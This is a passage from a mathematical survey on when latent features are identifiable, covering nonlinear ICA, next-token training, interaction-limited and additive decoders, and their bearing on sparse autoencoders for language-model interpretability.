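$$(\ell_1',\dots,\ell_n',\;\ell_1'',\dots,\ell_n'').$$

The variability condition requires that, for every $z$, there are $2n+1$ values $u_0,\dots,u_{2n}$ such that subtracting the vector at $u_0$ from the vectors at the other $2n$ values gives linearly independent differences.

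The number $2n+1$ comes from counting unknowns. Suppose that other features $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are also independent for every $u$, and treat each true feature as a function of them. The log density of $w$ is the sum of the $\ell_i$ plus a term $V(w)$ for the change in volume between the two coordinate systems. Independence means that the mixed derivative with respect to any two of the new features is zero. For $w_1$ and $w_2$,

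$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\ell_i''\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_1}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_2}+\ell_i'\,\frac{\partial^2z_i}{\partial w_1\partial w_2}\right)+\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial w_1\partial w_2}=0.$$

When $u$ changes, only the $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ change. Each feature contributes two unknowns, a product of slopes and a mixed derivative, so there are $2n$ unknowns. Subtracting the equation for one value of $u$ from the others removes the volume term. The remaining $2n$ equations then force all $2n$ unknowns to be zero. Because each product of slopes is zero, $z_i$ can't vary with both $w_1$ and $w_2$. Repeating the argument for every pair of new features shows that each true feature is a function of only one new feature. The features are therefore identifiable up to their order and a one-to-one function applied to each separately.

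The condition fails in the "coffee" and "star" example. Only one number per feature changes with $u$, and $\ell_i''$ is always zero, so the differences span at most $n$ dimensions instead of $2n$. The same 2019 paper has a weaker theorem for such cases. With $n+1$ suitable values of $u$, one can recover the strengths up to a linear mixture, which linear ICA can then separate. If the features are Gaussian with zero mean and only their variances change, one recovers a linear mixture of their squares, so their signs are lost.

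These theorems also come with a training method, in which a neural network learns to distinguish real pairs $(x,u)$ from pairs in which the values of $u$ have been shuffled. The network's score is a sum of terms that each depend on $u$ and one learned quantity. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the learned quantities match the features up to the ambiguities above. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues extended the theory to noisy data with iVAE, a variational autoencoder whose distribution over the latent features depends on $u$.

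One can't create side information from the activations themselves. Suppose $x_1 = z_1+z_2$ and $u = x_1$. Given $u$, $z_2$ determines $z_1$, so the features are no longer independent. Using each activation's cluster as $u$ would usually fail for the same reason.

Time can also provide side information. If a recording's statistics change over time, the time index can serve as $u$. If each feature depends on its own past, the previous observation can serve as $u$. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their 2023 review that this helps because the features must be independent of each other across every delay as well as at the same moment, which the Darmois construction doesn't ensure.

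### Side information for language models

For language model activations, candidates for $u$ include the language of the text, the position of the token, the document and the previous tokens. Each candidate would need enough variety, and the features would have to be independent given it. The theorems above also assume as many features as dimensions, which superposition violates.

Language takes too few values. With 100 languages, the general theorem covers at most 49 features, and the weaker one at most 99. Position takes thousands of values, but many features probably change little between, say, the 500th and the 600th token. A large training set has plenty of documents, but features are unlikely to be independent within a document. In an article about Starbucks, "coffee" and "star" will often be active at the same token.

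The 2023 review describes an extension of nonlinear ICA in which features may depend on each other, as long as the dependence is the same for every value of $u$. That condition is also doubtful for text, since "coffee" and "star" probably occur together more often in business news than in astronomy.

The previous tokens are the most informative candidate, but independence fails here for a more basic reason. In most language models, an activation is a function of the tokens up to and including its own position, so given all previous tokens, only the current token can vary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the current token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits of information. A feature that is active 1% of the time carries about 0.081 bits, and the information in independent features adds up, so at most about 205 such features could be independent given the previous tokens.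 The real limit is lower, because the previous tokens usually make some continuations much more likely than others. A token such as "Canada" also turns on many features at once.

In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues allow features to influence each other both within a token and across tokens. They assume that the decoder and all these influences are linear, and that there are no more features than dimensions. They prove that the features are then identifiable only up to an invertible linear mixture, unless one restricts the influences within a token.

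To see why, suppose that "coffee" raises "star" at the same token by half its own strength. Let $w_2 = z_2 - \tfrac12z_1$ be the rest of "star". Then

$$z_1d_1+z_2d_2 = z_1\big(d_1+\tfrac12d_2\big)+w_2d_2.$$

The features $z_1$ and $w_2$ can describe the same activations if the influences from earlier tokens are adjusted to match. Song and colleagues propose to select the right features by preferring sparse influences within a token. Here, that criterion selects the wrong pair, because $z_1$ and $w_2$ don't influence each other within a token. It could select the original pair only if it also included influences from earlier tokens and those were simpler for that pair.

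### What next-token training determines

Next-token training provides another kind of side information, because every activation comes with the token that follows. Let $s$ be the text so far and $x(s)$ the activation that the model uses to predict the next token $y$. The model multiplies $x(s)$ by a learned vector $g_y$ for each token and converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities:

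$$p(y\mid s)=\frac{e^{x(s)\cdot g_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{x(s)\cdot g_{y'}}}.$$

The vectors $g_y$ together form the unembedding. For two tokens $y$ and $y_0$, the denominator cancels:

$$x(s)\cdot(g_y-g_{y_0})=\log\frac{p(y\mid s)}{p(y_0\mid s)}.$$

If a second model makes exactly the same predictions with activations $x'(s)$ and vectors $g'_y$, the right side is the same for both models. Now choose $d+1$ tokens, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. They give $d$ difference vectors $g_y-g_{y_0}$. If these are linearly independent, one can solve for $x(s)$ and obtain

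$$x(s)=B\,x'(s)$$

with a matrix $B$ that is the same for every text. Nelson and colleagues restate this result, which Roeder and colleagues published in 2021. The requirement on the difference vectors is called the diversity condition. With 4,096 dimensions, it requires 4,097 suitable tokens, and the vocabularies of large models have many more tokens than that. The features don't have to be independent, because the theorem is only about agreement between models.

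The argument requires the predictions to match exactly. Nelson and colleagues cite later work by Nielsen and colleagues, who showed that two models can have very different activations even if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is small. This divergence is the average difference in log probability, weighted by how likely each token is, so rare tokens barely affect it. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-9}$ and another gives it $10^{-6}$, the divergence is only about $10^{-6}$, but the log ratio in the derivation changes by 6.9. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore compares models by their logits, but it covers only the last activation before the output.

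To move from agreement to truth, one needs a model of how the next token depends on the features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that the logits of the correct predictions are linear in the features, given by $Wz$ for some matrix $W$. Let $n'$ be the rank of $W$ after subtracting a constant shift that doesn't affect the predictions. This is the number of independent directions among the features that matter for prediction. If the activation has at least $n'$ dimensions, every optimal model has activations of the form

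$$x = Az+\nu(z),$$

where $\nu(z)$ lies in directions that the unembedding ignores. The part that affects predictions is linear in the features, but $\nu(z)$ can be any function of them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about these ignored directions and concludes that good next-token prediction does not guarantee a well-behaved internal state.

If the activation's dimension $d$ is less than $n'$, Zhou and Klindt prove that under some conditions the optimal activation is generally nonlinear in the features. They tested this with $n'=8$ and $d$ from 2 to 10. Nonlinear encoders matched the correct predictions better than linear ones when $d$ was below 8, and both matched them almost perfectly from 8 on. A language model's vocabulary is much larger than $d$, so $n'$ could exceed $d$ in real models. Training alone could then lead features to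 combine nonlinearly, even if the correct logits were linear in them.

The theorem allows for interactions if products count as features. If the logits depend on $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1z_2$, the part of the activation that affects predictions is a linear function of $(z_1,z_2,z_1z_2)$, so it lies on the earlier saddle-shaped surface, up to a linear map. Training determines the surface but not whether the product is a third feature or an interaction. If all three terms remain distinguishable and the strengths vary continuously, forbidding squared terms would still single out $z_1$ and $z_2$, because linear maps keep straight lines straight.

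### Log posteriors and dependent concepts

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete concepts instead of continuous features. In its model, a configuration $c$ specifies the value of every concept, and the next token depends on the text so far, $s$, only through $c$. The concepts may depend on each other in any way. Liu and colleagues argue that the activation is then approximately a linear function of the log posteriors $\log p(c\mid s)$, the log probabilities of each configuration given the text.

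Their derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\log p(y\mid s)=\log p(y\mid c)+\log p(c\mid s)-\log p(c\mid s,y)$$

for every configuration $c$ that is still possible. Averaging both sides over $p(c\mid y)$ and subtracting the same equation for a reference token $y_0$ gives

$$x(s)\cdot(g_y-g_{y_0})=\sum_c\big[p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)\big]\log p(c\mid s)+\text{constant}-\text{remainder}.$$

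With $d+1$ diverse tokens, one can again solve for $x(s)$. The remainder comes from the terms $\log p(c\mid s,y)$. To keep the remainder small, Liu and colleagues assume that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, that $p(c\mid y)$ differs little between the chosen tokens, and that $p(c\mid s,y)$ doesn't change much when one of these tokens replaces another.

The assumption about $p(c\mid y)$ can also weaken the signal, because the log posteriors are multiplied by the differences $p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)$. As these differences shrink, both the signal and the remainder shrink, so the approximation is useful only if the remainder shrinks faster.

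Two on/off concepts, "coffee" ($c_1$) and "star" ($c_2$), show what happens when concepts are dependent. One can write the log posterior of any configuration as

$$\log p(c_1,c_2\mid s)=\theta_0+\theta_1c_1+\theta_2c_2+\theta_{12}c_1c_2,$$

where the four numbers $\theta$ depend on the text. For each token, the differences $p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)$ sum to zero, so $\theta_0$ drops out. Without the remainder, the activation is

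$$x(s)=\theta_1a_1+\theta_2a_2+\theta_{12}a_{12}+b$$

with fixed vectors $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_{12}$ and $b$. If the concepts are independent given the text, $\theta_{12}$ is zero, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their log-odds. The activation is then additive, with one direction per concept.

If they are dependent, there is a third term, and $\theta_1$ becomes the log-odds of "coffee" when "star" is absent. Suppose that the text makes each concept 50% likely, but that there is an 80% chance that both are present or both absent. The log-odds of "coffee" are then 0, but $\theta_1=-1.39$ and $\theta_{12}=2.77$. In general, the log-odds of "coffee" are

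$$\theta_1+\log\frac{1+e^{\theta_2+\theta_{12}}}{1+e^{\theta_2}},$$

which isn't linear in the $\theta$s, so a linear probe can't read them exactly in every text. The third term resembles the pair term $z_1z_2b_{12}$, but its coefficient is a separate quantity, not a product of the other two. An atom along $a_{12}$ would track how strongly the text links the two concepts. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might mistake it for a concept of its own.

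Dependence between concepts also uses up dimensions quickly. With $k$ on/off concepts and no restriction on how they depend on each other, the log posteriors have $2^k-1$ such terms, so 12 concepts need 4,095 directions to keep all terms separate. The same number of directions is enough for 90 concepts if only pairs depend on each other directly, and for 4,095 concepts if all are independent given the text. A real model can store more terms than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, but then the activation no longer determines all of them.

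Comparing texts that differ in only one concept can avoid some of these problems. If $\theta_2$ and $\theta_{12}$ are the same in two texts, subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels them and leaves only $a_1$. Liu and colleagues tested a related prediction on models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, using 27 sets of word pairs that each differ in one binary concept. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the pairs' activations and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier's direction matched the difference for its own concept much better than the differences for other concepts. This supports the theory only weakly, because a classifier trained on the same pairs tends to align with their difference anyway.

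### Intermediate layers

Researchers often train SAEs on middle layers, while the results above are about the last activation before the output. Nelson and colleagues extend statistical identifiability, or agreement between training runs, to earlier layers. Their theorem assumes that the outputs of the network are identifiable and that the layers after the chosen one roughly preserve distances. Specifically, small changes to the activation may not grow or shrink by more than a factor of $1+L$ on their way to the output. Activations from different training runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

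$$\epsilon=c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on $L$.

The bound loosens quickly as $L$ grows. The square root is 0 if distances stay exactly the same, about 0.14 for $L=0.01$ and 0.46 for $L=0.1$. If the later layers remove all changes along some direction, no finite $L$ satisfies the condition. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test, although some common training techniques push networks toward preserving distances. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some agreement in middle layers, but it doesn't show how much there is in a given language model.

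Nelson and colleagues also prove that linear ICA can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. After ICA, the representations agree up to the order and sign of their components, with an error of at most $K\epsilon+K'\epsilon^2$ for constants $K$ and $K'$ that don't depend on $\epsilon$. This result requires the representation to have clearly non-Gaussian components that ICA can find. Like principal component analysis, linear ICA returns at most $d$ components.

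### What a linear ambiguity leaves open

If two models' activations differ only by an invertible linear map $B$, linear probes can read the same properties from both. Parallel directions also stay parallel, so if the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman" in one model, it is in the other too.

Sparse codes also carry over. If $x=Dz$, then $Bx=(BD)z$, so the same features are active with the same strengths, and only the atoms change. But the map doesn't determine which dictionary is right, because mixtures such as $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ fit both models equally well.

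Angles and lengths can change too. Let $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0,1)$, and let $B$ keep $d_1$ fixed and map $d_2$ to $(1,1)$. The two directions are perpendicular in one model and 45° apart in the other, even though both models make the same predictions. The cosine similarity between two atoms therefore depends partly on which of these models training happens to produce. The change in length also affects SAEs, because they minimize squared error. Leaving out "star" at strength 1 adds 1 to the squared error in one model and 2 in the other, so an SAE that can use only a few atoms per activation might keep different features in the two models.

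Removing the ambiguity requires a further assumption. If the features are independent and no more numerous than the dimensions, linear ICA can remove it. When there are more features than dimensions, sparse coding is the main alternative. Zhou and Klindt also show that nonnegative activations can help. In one of their models, with as many features as dimensions, the activations with the lowest average squared length among the optimal ones represent each feature in a single neuron. In their simulations, networks with and without nonnegative outputs recovered the features almost perfectly up to a linear mixture, but individual neurons aligned with individual features only when the features were sparse and the outputs were nonnegative.

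Liu and colleagues used their 27 concepts to test how well SAEs separate the mixture in language models. They trained four types of SAE on the last hidden layer of three Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each concept, they picked the atom whose activity correlated best with the probability from a supervised linear classifier. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every type of SAE. Linear ambiguity may not be the only cause, because the SAEs also reconstructed the activations imperfectly, and the classifiers only estimate what the model represents.

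## Limits on how features combine that make them recoverable

Instead of using side information, one can constrain the decoder. For any invertible change of features $v$, the decoder $f\circ v$ with features $v^{-1}(z)$ gives the same activations as the true decoder $f$ with features $z$, so the constraint has to exclude $f\circ v$ whenever $v$ mixes features. Forbidding squared terms did this for the saddle. Other theorems restrict the decoder's angles, the sparsity of its derivatives, its degree as a polynomial or the way features interact.

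### Angles and sparse derivatives

Column $i$ of a decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives, describes how the activation moves when feature $i$ changes slightly. A conformal decoder preserves angles, so these columns are perpendicular and equally long at every point. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, with a conformal decoder, three or more independent features are identifiable up to order, sign, shift and a common scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. But few decoders are conformal. When the activation has as many dimensions as there are features, a theorem by Liouville allows only rotations, reflections, shifts, rescalings and inversions in a sphere.

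Requiring perpendicular columns of any length allows many more decoders but gives only a local guarantee. One can't smoothly deform a known decoder of this type into another that gives the same distribution of activations if the decoder stays fixed near the edges of the feature range. There may still be wrong solutions that no such deformation reaches.

Neither class has room for products. In the pair model, the columns for "coffee" and "star" are $d_1+z_2b_{12}$ and $d_2+z_1b_{12}$, and their inner product is

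$$d_1\cdot d_2+z_1\,d_1\cdot b_{12}+z_2\,d_2\cdot b_{12}+z_1z_2\lVert b_{12}\rVert^2.$$

This is zero throughout a region only if $b_{12}=0$ and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular. The condition therefore excludes superposition as well as interactions.

Another approach is to choose the decoder whose Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, prove that this identifies independent features up to order and a one-to-one function of each. Their main condition is that, for every feature, there is a set of activation coordinates that all depend on that feature and have no other feature in common. They also assume as many coordinates as features and rule out certain cancellations between Jacobian entries. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses a similar argument for concepts when only some of them change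 between settings. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) relies on "anchor" coordinates that each depend on a single feature, which also make the number of features identifiable.

For the activations $x=(z_1,z_2,z_1z_2)$, the Jacobian of the multiplying pair has four nonzero entries and that of the rotated pair has six, so a preference for sparse Jacobians favors the multiplying pair. But if the activation space is rotated so that $d_1$, $d_2$ and $b_{12}$ no longer lie along the coordinate axes, both Jacobians usually have six nonzero entries. Features in superposition typically spread over many coordinates, so a sparse Jacobian is not a reliable assumption for dictionary learning.

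### Polynomial decoders

Requiring the decoder to be a polynomial of degree at most two in the features excludes most alternatives on the saddle. If features $w_1$ and $w_2$ give the same activations through another such decoder, then $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1z_2$ are all polynomials of degree at most two in $w_1$ and $w_2$. The degree of a product is the sum of the degrees, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ must each have degree one. The true features are therefore a linear mixture of the new ones plus a constant shift (an affine function). The rotated pair is such a mixture, so the requirement does not exclude it.

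*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for polynomials of any fixed degree. The learned decoder must have the same degree, and the features' possible values must fill some region of full dimension, but the features may otherwise depend on each other in any way. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) restates the theorem and adds that the number of features is identifiable.

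The theorem also requires the vectors that multiply the constant, the features, their squares and their products to be linearly independent. Without this, recovery up to an affine map can fail. If the features only add, one can define $w_2=z_2-z_1^2$ and write

$$z_1d_1+z_2d_2=z_1d_1+(w_2+z_1^2)\,d_2.$$

The right side has degree two and fits exactly, but $w_2$ is not an affine function of the true features. Linear independence requires many dimensions, however. With $m$ features and degree two, $(m+1)(m+2)/2$ vectors must be independent, so an activation with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 89 features. Ahuja and colleagues have a version for polynomials with few nonzero terms that needs fewer dimensions.

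One way to remove the remaining mixture is to assume that every combination of the features' individual values can occur, however rarely. If "coffee" and "star" both range from 0 to 1, their possible values fill a square. For the rotated pair, the same inputs fill a diamond, where an extreme value of $u$ forces $v$ to be zero. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the learned features' values are required to fill a box, only the features' order, scale and shift remain undetermined. The features can be correlated, but their ranges must be bounded, because rotating the whole plane leaves it unchanged.

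The other option is data in which one feature has a fixed value while the others vary. Suppose "coffee" is absent from a set of texts, and one learned feature is required to be constant on that set. This learned feature is an affine function of the true features, so it can stay constant while the other true features vary only if their coefficients are zero. It therefore depends only on "coffee". But someone has to select the texts, which amounts to labeling the feature in advance.

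### Orders of interaction

Limiting the degree restricts both each feature's own effect and its interactions with other features. Brady and colleagues separate the two by defining an order of interaction in terms of derivatives that must be zero everywhere. We write $\partial_i f$ for the derivative of the decoder $f$ with respect to $z_i$, and $f_l$ for coordinate $l$ of the decoder's output.

| Interaction between features $i$ and $j$ | Condition | Example |
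|---|---|---|
| At most zeroth order | $\partial_i f_l\,\partial_j f_l=0$ for every coordinate $l$ | $x=(z_1,z_2)$ |
| At most first order | $\partial_i\partial_j f=0$ | $x=z_1d_1+z_2d_2$ |
| At most second order | $\partial_i\partial_j\partial_k f=0$ for every $k$ | $x=z_1d_1+z_2d_2+z_1z_2b_{12}$ |

With zeroth-order interaction, no coordinate depends on both features. With first-order interaction, both can affect the same coordinate, but neither changes the other's effect. With second-order interaction, one feature can change the other's effect, but only at a constant rate. Repeated factors count toward the order, so a term such as $z_1^2z_2$ is third-order.

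The zeroth-order condition depends on the coordinate axes of the activation space, but the other two don't, because a linear map of the activations can't make a zero derivative nonzero. This independence from the axes is an advantage for language models, where next-token training determines the last activation at best up to a linear map. The second-order condition depends on how one measures the features. For example, if $z_1=w_1^3$, the product $z_1z_2$ becomes $w_1^3z_2$, which is of higher order in $w_1$ and $z_2$.

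### Interaction asymmetry

Brady and colleagues start from the idea that the parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than different concepts do. For example, a car can move without changing the street, while the front half of a car can't move without the back half. Different objects can still interact, as when a cube reflects a cylinder next to it, but this interaction is simpler than those among the parts of each object.

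Interaction asymmetry is a condition on groups of features called slots, one for each concept. A slot can contain several numbers, such as an object's position, size and color. The condition is that, for some $n$, different slots have at most $n$th-order interaction, while no slot can be divided into two parts that have at most $n$th-order interaction with each other. For a slot with a single number, the second half of the condition requires the derivative of order $n+1$ with respect to that number to be nonzero.

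Their main theorem covers $n=0$, $1$ and $2$, and assumes the following:

- The true decoder is invertible, and both it and its inverse have $n+1$ continuous derivatives.
- Interaction asymmetry holds for every value of the features, and it still holds after any invertible linear mixing of the numbers within a slot.
- The derivatives of order $n+1$ within each slot are linearly independent of the decoder's other derivatives up to that order. Brady and colleagues call their version of this condition sufficient independence.
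- The feature values that occur form a set of full dimension, with no thinner parts attached. One can move between any two points of this set without leaving it, and also between any two points that agree on one slot while keeping that slot fixed.
- The learned decoder has the same number of features as the true one, is smooth and invertible on the data, and has at most $n$th-order interaction between its slots.

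Each learned slot is then an invertible function of exactly one true slot. The theorem makes no assumption about how often different feature values occur, so the features may be strongly correlated.

When $n=2$, the third assumption is weaker here than in the paper, and the proof needs only this weaker version. The published condition requires the rank of all the derivatives together to equal a sum of the ranks for the separate slots. A nonzero vector $b_{12}$ between two slots counts towards both slots' ranks but only once towards the overall rank, so the equation can't hold. As written, the condition therefore excludes the interactions that $n=2$ is meant to allow.

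Brady and colleagues also derive the form of the allowed decoders. With one number per slot and $n=2$, it is

$$f(z)=\sum_i f_i(z_i)+\sum_{i<j}z_iz_j\,b_{ij}.$$

This is the pair model with a curve $f_i(z_i)$ in place of each straight line $z_id_i$. With $n=0$ or $n=1$, the products disappear.

### Why the theorem holds

The case of one number per slot and $n=1$ shows how the proof works. Treat the true features $z_i$ as functions of the learned features $w_1,w_2,\dots$. Because the learned decoder has at most first-order interaction, its mixed derivative with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ is zero. In terms of the true decoder, this means

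$$\sum_i\left(f_i'\,\frac{\partial^2z_i}{\partial w_1\partial w_2}+f_i''\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_1}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_2}\right)=0.$$

This has the same form as the equation in the nonlinear ICA proof, but $f_i'$ and $f_i''$ are now vectors. Their linear independence takes the place of the side information in forcing every product of slopes to be zero, so each true feature again depends on only one learned feature. With $n=2$, differentiating once more gives

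$$f_i'''\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_1}\right)^2\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_2}=0,$$

with the same consequence if $f_i'''$ is nonzero.

When each slot holds several numbers, a learned decoder that spreads one true slot over two of its own must reproduce the interactions within the true slot as interactions between its own slots. Those interactions are too complex for the class allowed between slots. A change of coordinates could sometimes remove the excess interaction, so the theorem requires interaction asymmetry to still hold after linear mixing within a slot.

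### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, earlier proved a similar theorem for decoders that are sums of one function per slot. They show that a decoder has this form exactly when its mixed second derivatives between slots are zero, which is the case $n=1$. Their example is an image of two moving balls, each contributing its own part of the picture. The theorem guarantees that the balls can be separated from each other, but the coordinates of each ball's position may remain mixed.

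An SAE's decoder is additive too, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. Lachapelle and colleagues require each slot's function to be "sufficiently nonlinear", and Brady and colleagues show that this implies their own conditions for $n=1$. Each SAE atom contributes a fixed direction scaled by its coefficient, so $f_i''=0$. Some form of the requirement is necessary, because when every $f_i$ is linear, additivity can't rule out any invertible linear mixture of the features. An SAE therefore has to rely on sparsity to identify its features.

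The saddle example has curved terms but fails the independence condition. For any nonzero number $t$, let $u=z_1+tz_2$ and $v=z_1-tz_2$. Then

$$x=\left(\frac{u+v}{2},\;\frac{u-v}{2t},\;\frac{u^2-v^2}{4t}\right),$$

which is additive in $u$ and $v$. With $t=1$, this is the rotated pair from before, apart from scale, but every other value of $t$ works as well. The second derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ both point along $b_{12}$, so they are not linearly independent. Requiring additivity here excludes the pair that multiplies and leaves infinitely many others.

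Some multiplicative decoders become additive after a known transformation. If each coordinate of the activation is the exponential of a sum of one function per feature, the features' contributions multiply, but taking logarithms restores the sum. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that their theorem then applies, as it does with any other known, invertible function applied to the sum. This doesn't help with the pair model in general, because no single known function turns all its coordinates into sums. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) also assumes a known final function, applied to a linear mixture of the features. Without assumptions about how the features are distributed, its result leaves an arbitrary rotation undetermined.

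### Combinations that never occurred in training

Limits on how features interact also determine the activations for new combinations of features. Suppose that "coffee" and "star" each have strengths from 0 to 3 in the training data, but the two strengths never add up to more than 3. In the pair model, the mixed derivative is $b_{12}$ everywhere, so a small region in which both strengths vary is enough to determine $b_{12}$. The activation for strengths $(3,3)$ must then be $3d_1+3d_2+9b_{12}$, even though no training input had those strengths.

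Brady and colleagues prove for $n=0$, $1$ and $2$ that if the learned slots match the true ones on the training data, they also match on every combination of slot values that occurred separately in that data. This requires the true and learned decoders to have at most $n$th-order interaction for all feature values, including those outside the training data. Lachapelle and colleagues had already proved the additive case. In their example, a model trained without images of both balls high up can still generate such an image.

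The theorem again requires a training set of full dimension. If "coffee" and "star" never occur together, every choice of $b_{12}$ fits the data equally well, so the data don't determine the activation when both are active. Many pairs of features in a large dictionary probably occur together rarely or never.

### Experiments on images of objects

Enforcing these conditions exactly requires high-order derivatives, so it is practical only for small problems. Brady and colleagues therefore trained an image autoencoder with two penalties that approximate the conditions. Its decoder is a transformer in which each pixel distributes its attention over the slots. The interaction penalty sums the products of each pixel's attention weights on different slots, so it is zero when every pixel attends to only one slot. The information penalty, which is standard in variational autoencoders, discourages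 the model from using more features than necessary.

The tests of the model used two sets of images. Sprites shows two to four objects on a black background, with almost no interaction between them. CLEVR6 shows two to six objects with shadows and reflections. The object score measures how well the true objects match the groups formed by assigning each pixel to the slot that affects it most. The separation score is the average share of a pixel's sensitivity that belongs to its most influential slot. Both scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

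| Model | Sprites: object score | Sprites: separation | CLEVR6: object score | CLEVR6: separation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Information penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention with separate decoding | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

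Most of the improvement came from the information penalty. Adding the interaction penalty raised the separation score by two to four points, but using it alone on CLEVR6 made both scores worse. Brady and colleagues note that the information penalty sometimes reduces interactions by itself, so the two effects are hard to separate. The existing method in the last row decodes each slot almost independently. It has the best scores on CLEVR6 but, unlike the model with both penalties, it fails to reproduce reflections.

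These results are only weak evidence for the theorem with $n=2$. The interaction penalty pushes the decoder toward zeroth-order interaction, not toward products with a constant rate. The tests also measured whether the model separates objects in familiar kinds of scenes, not whether it handles new combinations.

### Mechanistic independence

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, place these results in a larger family. They call features mechanistically independent if they act on the data in sufficiently separate ways, whether or not they are statistically independent. They define four versions of this:

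- Type D: no coordinate responds to both features.
- Type M: features may share coordinates, but neither feature's set of coordinates contains the other's.
- Type S: every local change of coordinates that mixes the features gives a Jacobian with more nonzero entries than the best one that keeps them separate.
- Type H$_n$: the mixed derivatives of order $n$ between the features are zero.

Type D is the same as zeroth-order interaction. H$_2$ corresponds to Brady and colleagues' $n=1$, and H$_3$ to their $n=2$. Type D implies all the others, H$_2$ implies H$_3$, and so on. Type S implies Type M if each slot uses the coordinates that make the Jacobian sparsest.

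The saddle shows how these criteria can disagree. Its features interact to second order, so they satisfy H$_3$ but not H$_2$. "Coffee" affects the first and third coordinates and "star" the second and third, so they also satisfy Type M. They don't satisfy Type S, however. Replace "star" with the product $p=z_1z_2$. Wherever "coffee" is active,

$$x=\left(z_1,\;\frac{p}{z_1},\;p\right),$$

and this Jacobian also has four nonzero entries. Matthes and colleagues show that single-number features satisfy Type S if each shares fewer than half of its coordinates with the others, and here each shares exactly half. Their theorem for Type M avoids the problem by assuming that mixing features never cancels entries of the Jacobian, which is what happens in this description.

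For each type, Matthes and colleagues prove that the slots are identifiable if none can be divided further and the learned decoder satisfies the same type. Types M and H$_n$ need additional conditions. For H$_n$, the main one is a weaker form of sufficient independence that allows nonzero products between slots. The H$_n$ theorem covers every $n\ge2$ instead of only the first few orders. If the model has fewer slots than the true decoder, each learned slot combines whole true slots.

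They also replace invertibility with local invertibility. Two different sets of features may then give the same data, as when two identical objects swap places, but small changes to the features must still change the data. In an experiment on synthetic data with two, three or five slots, they penalized coordinates that respond to several slots instead of enforcing Type S. This worked when the slots shared few coordinates, but training became more likely to end in a poor solution as they shared more.

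### Why sparse dictionaries fall outside these theorems

For $n=2$, the decoder needs a nonzero third derivative with respect to each one-dimensional feature. In the pair model, the feature's own term is $z_id_i$, whose second and third derivatives are zero. These derivatives are also zero for any multilinear decoder, meaning one that is linear in each feature when the others are held constant. Such decoders satisfy the limit on interactions between features but not the third-derivative requirement.

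On the saddle, the multiplying pair and the rotated pair both have at most second-order interaction, so the class of decoders for $n=2$ contains both. Since $n$ is usually unknown, Brady and colleagues recommend making interactions as small as possible. A method that minimized the order of interaction would select a rotated pair, because its features only add. Their actual penalty is on shared outputs and might favor the multiplying pair, which shares one coordinate while the rotated pair shares all three, but this difference again depends on the coordinate axes.

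Recovering multilinear features without sparsity therefore requires restricting each feature's own term as well as its products with other features, as the ban on squares did.

Putting "coffee" and "star" into one slot doesn't help either. The theorem for $n=1$ requires that no linear mixture of a slot's features divides it into parts that only add, and the rotated pair divides this slot that way. But three features can form a valid slot. If "coffee", "star" and "city" all interact in pairs, along three linearly independent vectors, no linear mixture divides them into parts that only add. If the decoder is a sum of such triples and all the vectors involved are linearly independent, the theorem identifies each triple as a unit, but not the three features within it.

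The recovery conditions also limit how many features an activation can have. For single-number features with $n=1$, the vectors $f_i'$ and $f_i''$ must all be linearly independent, so each feature takes up at least two dimensions. For $n=2$, the vectors $\partial_if$ and $f_i'''$ lead to the same limit. A 4,096-dimensional activation can therefore have at most 2,048 such features, while an SAE's dictionary often has tens of thousands of atoms or more.

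With more features than dimensions, a smooth decoder also can't be invertible on any full-dimensional region of feature values. Sparsity can restore invertibility by limiting which values occur. In some linear dictionaries, for instance, any two different codes with few active features give different activations. Song and colleagues use this argument to extend their theory to sparse codes with more features than dimensions.

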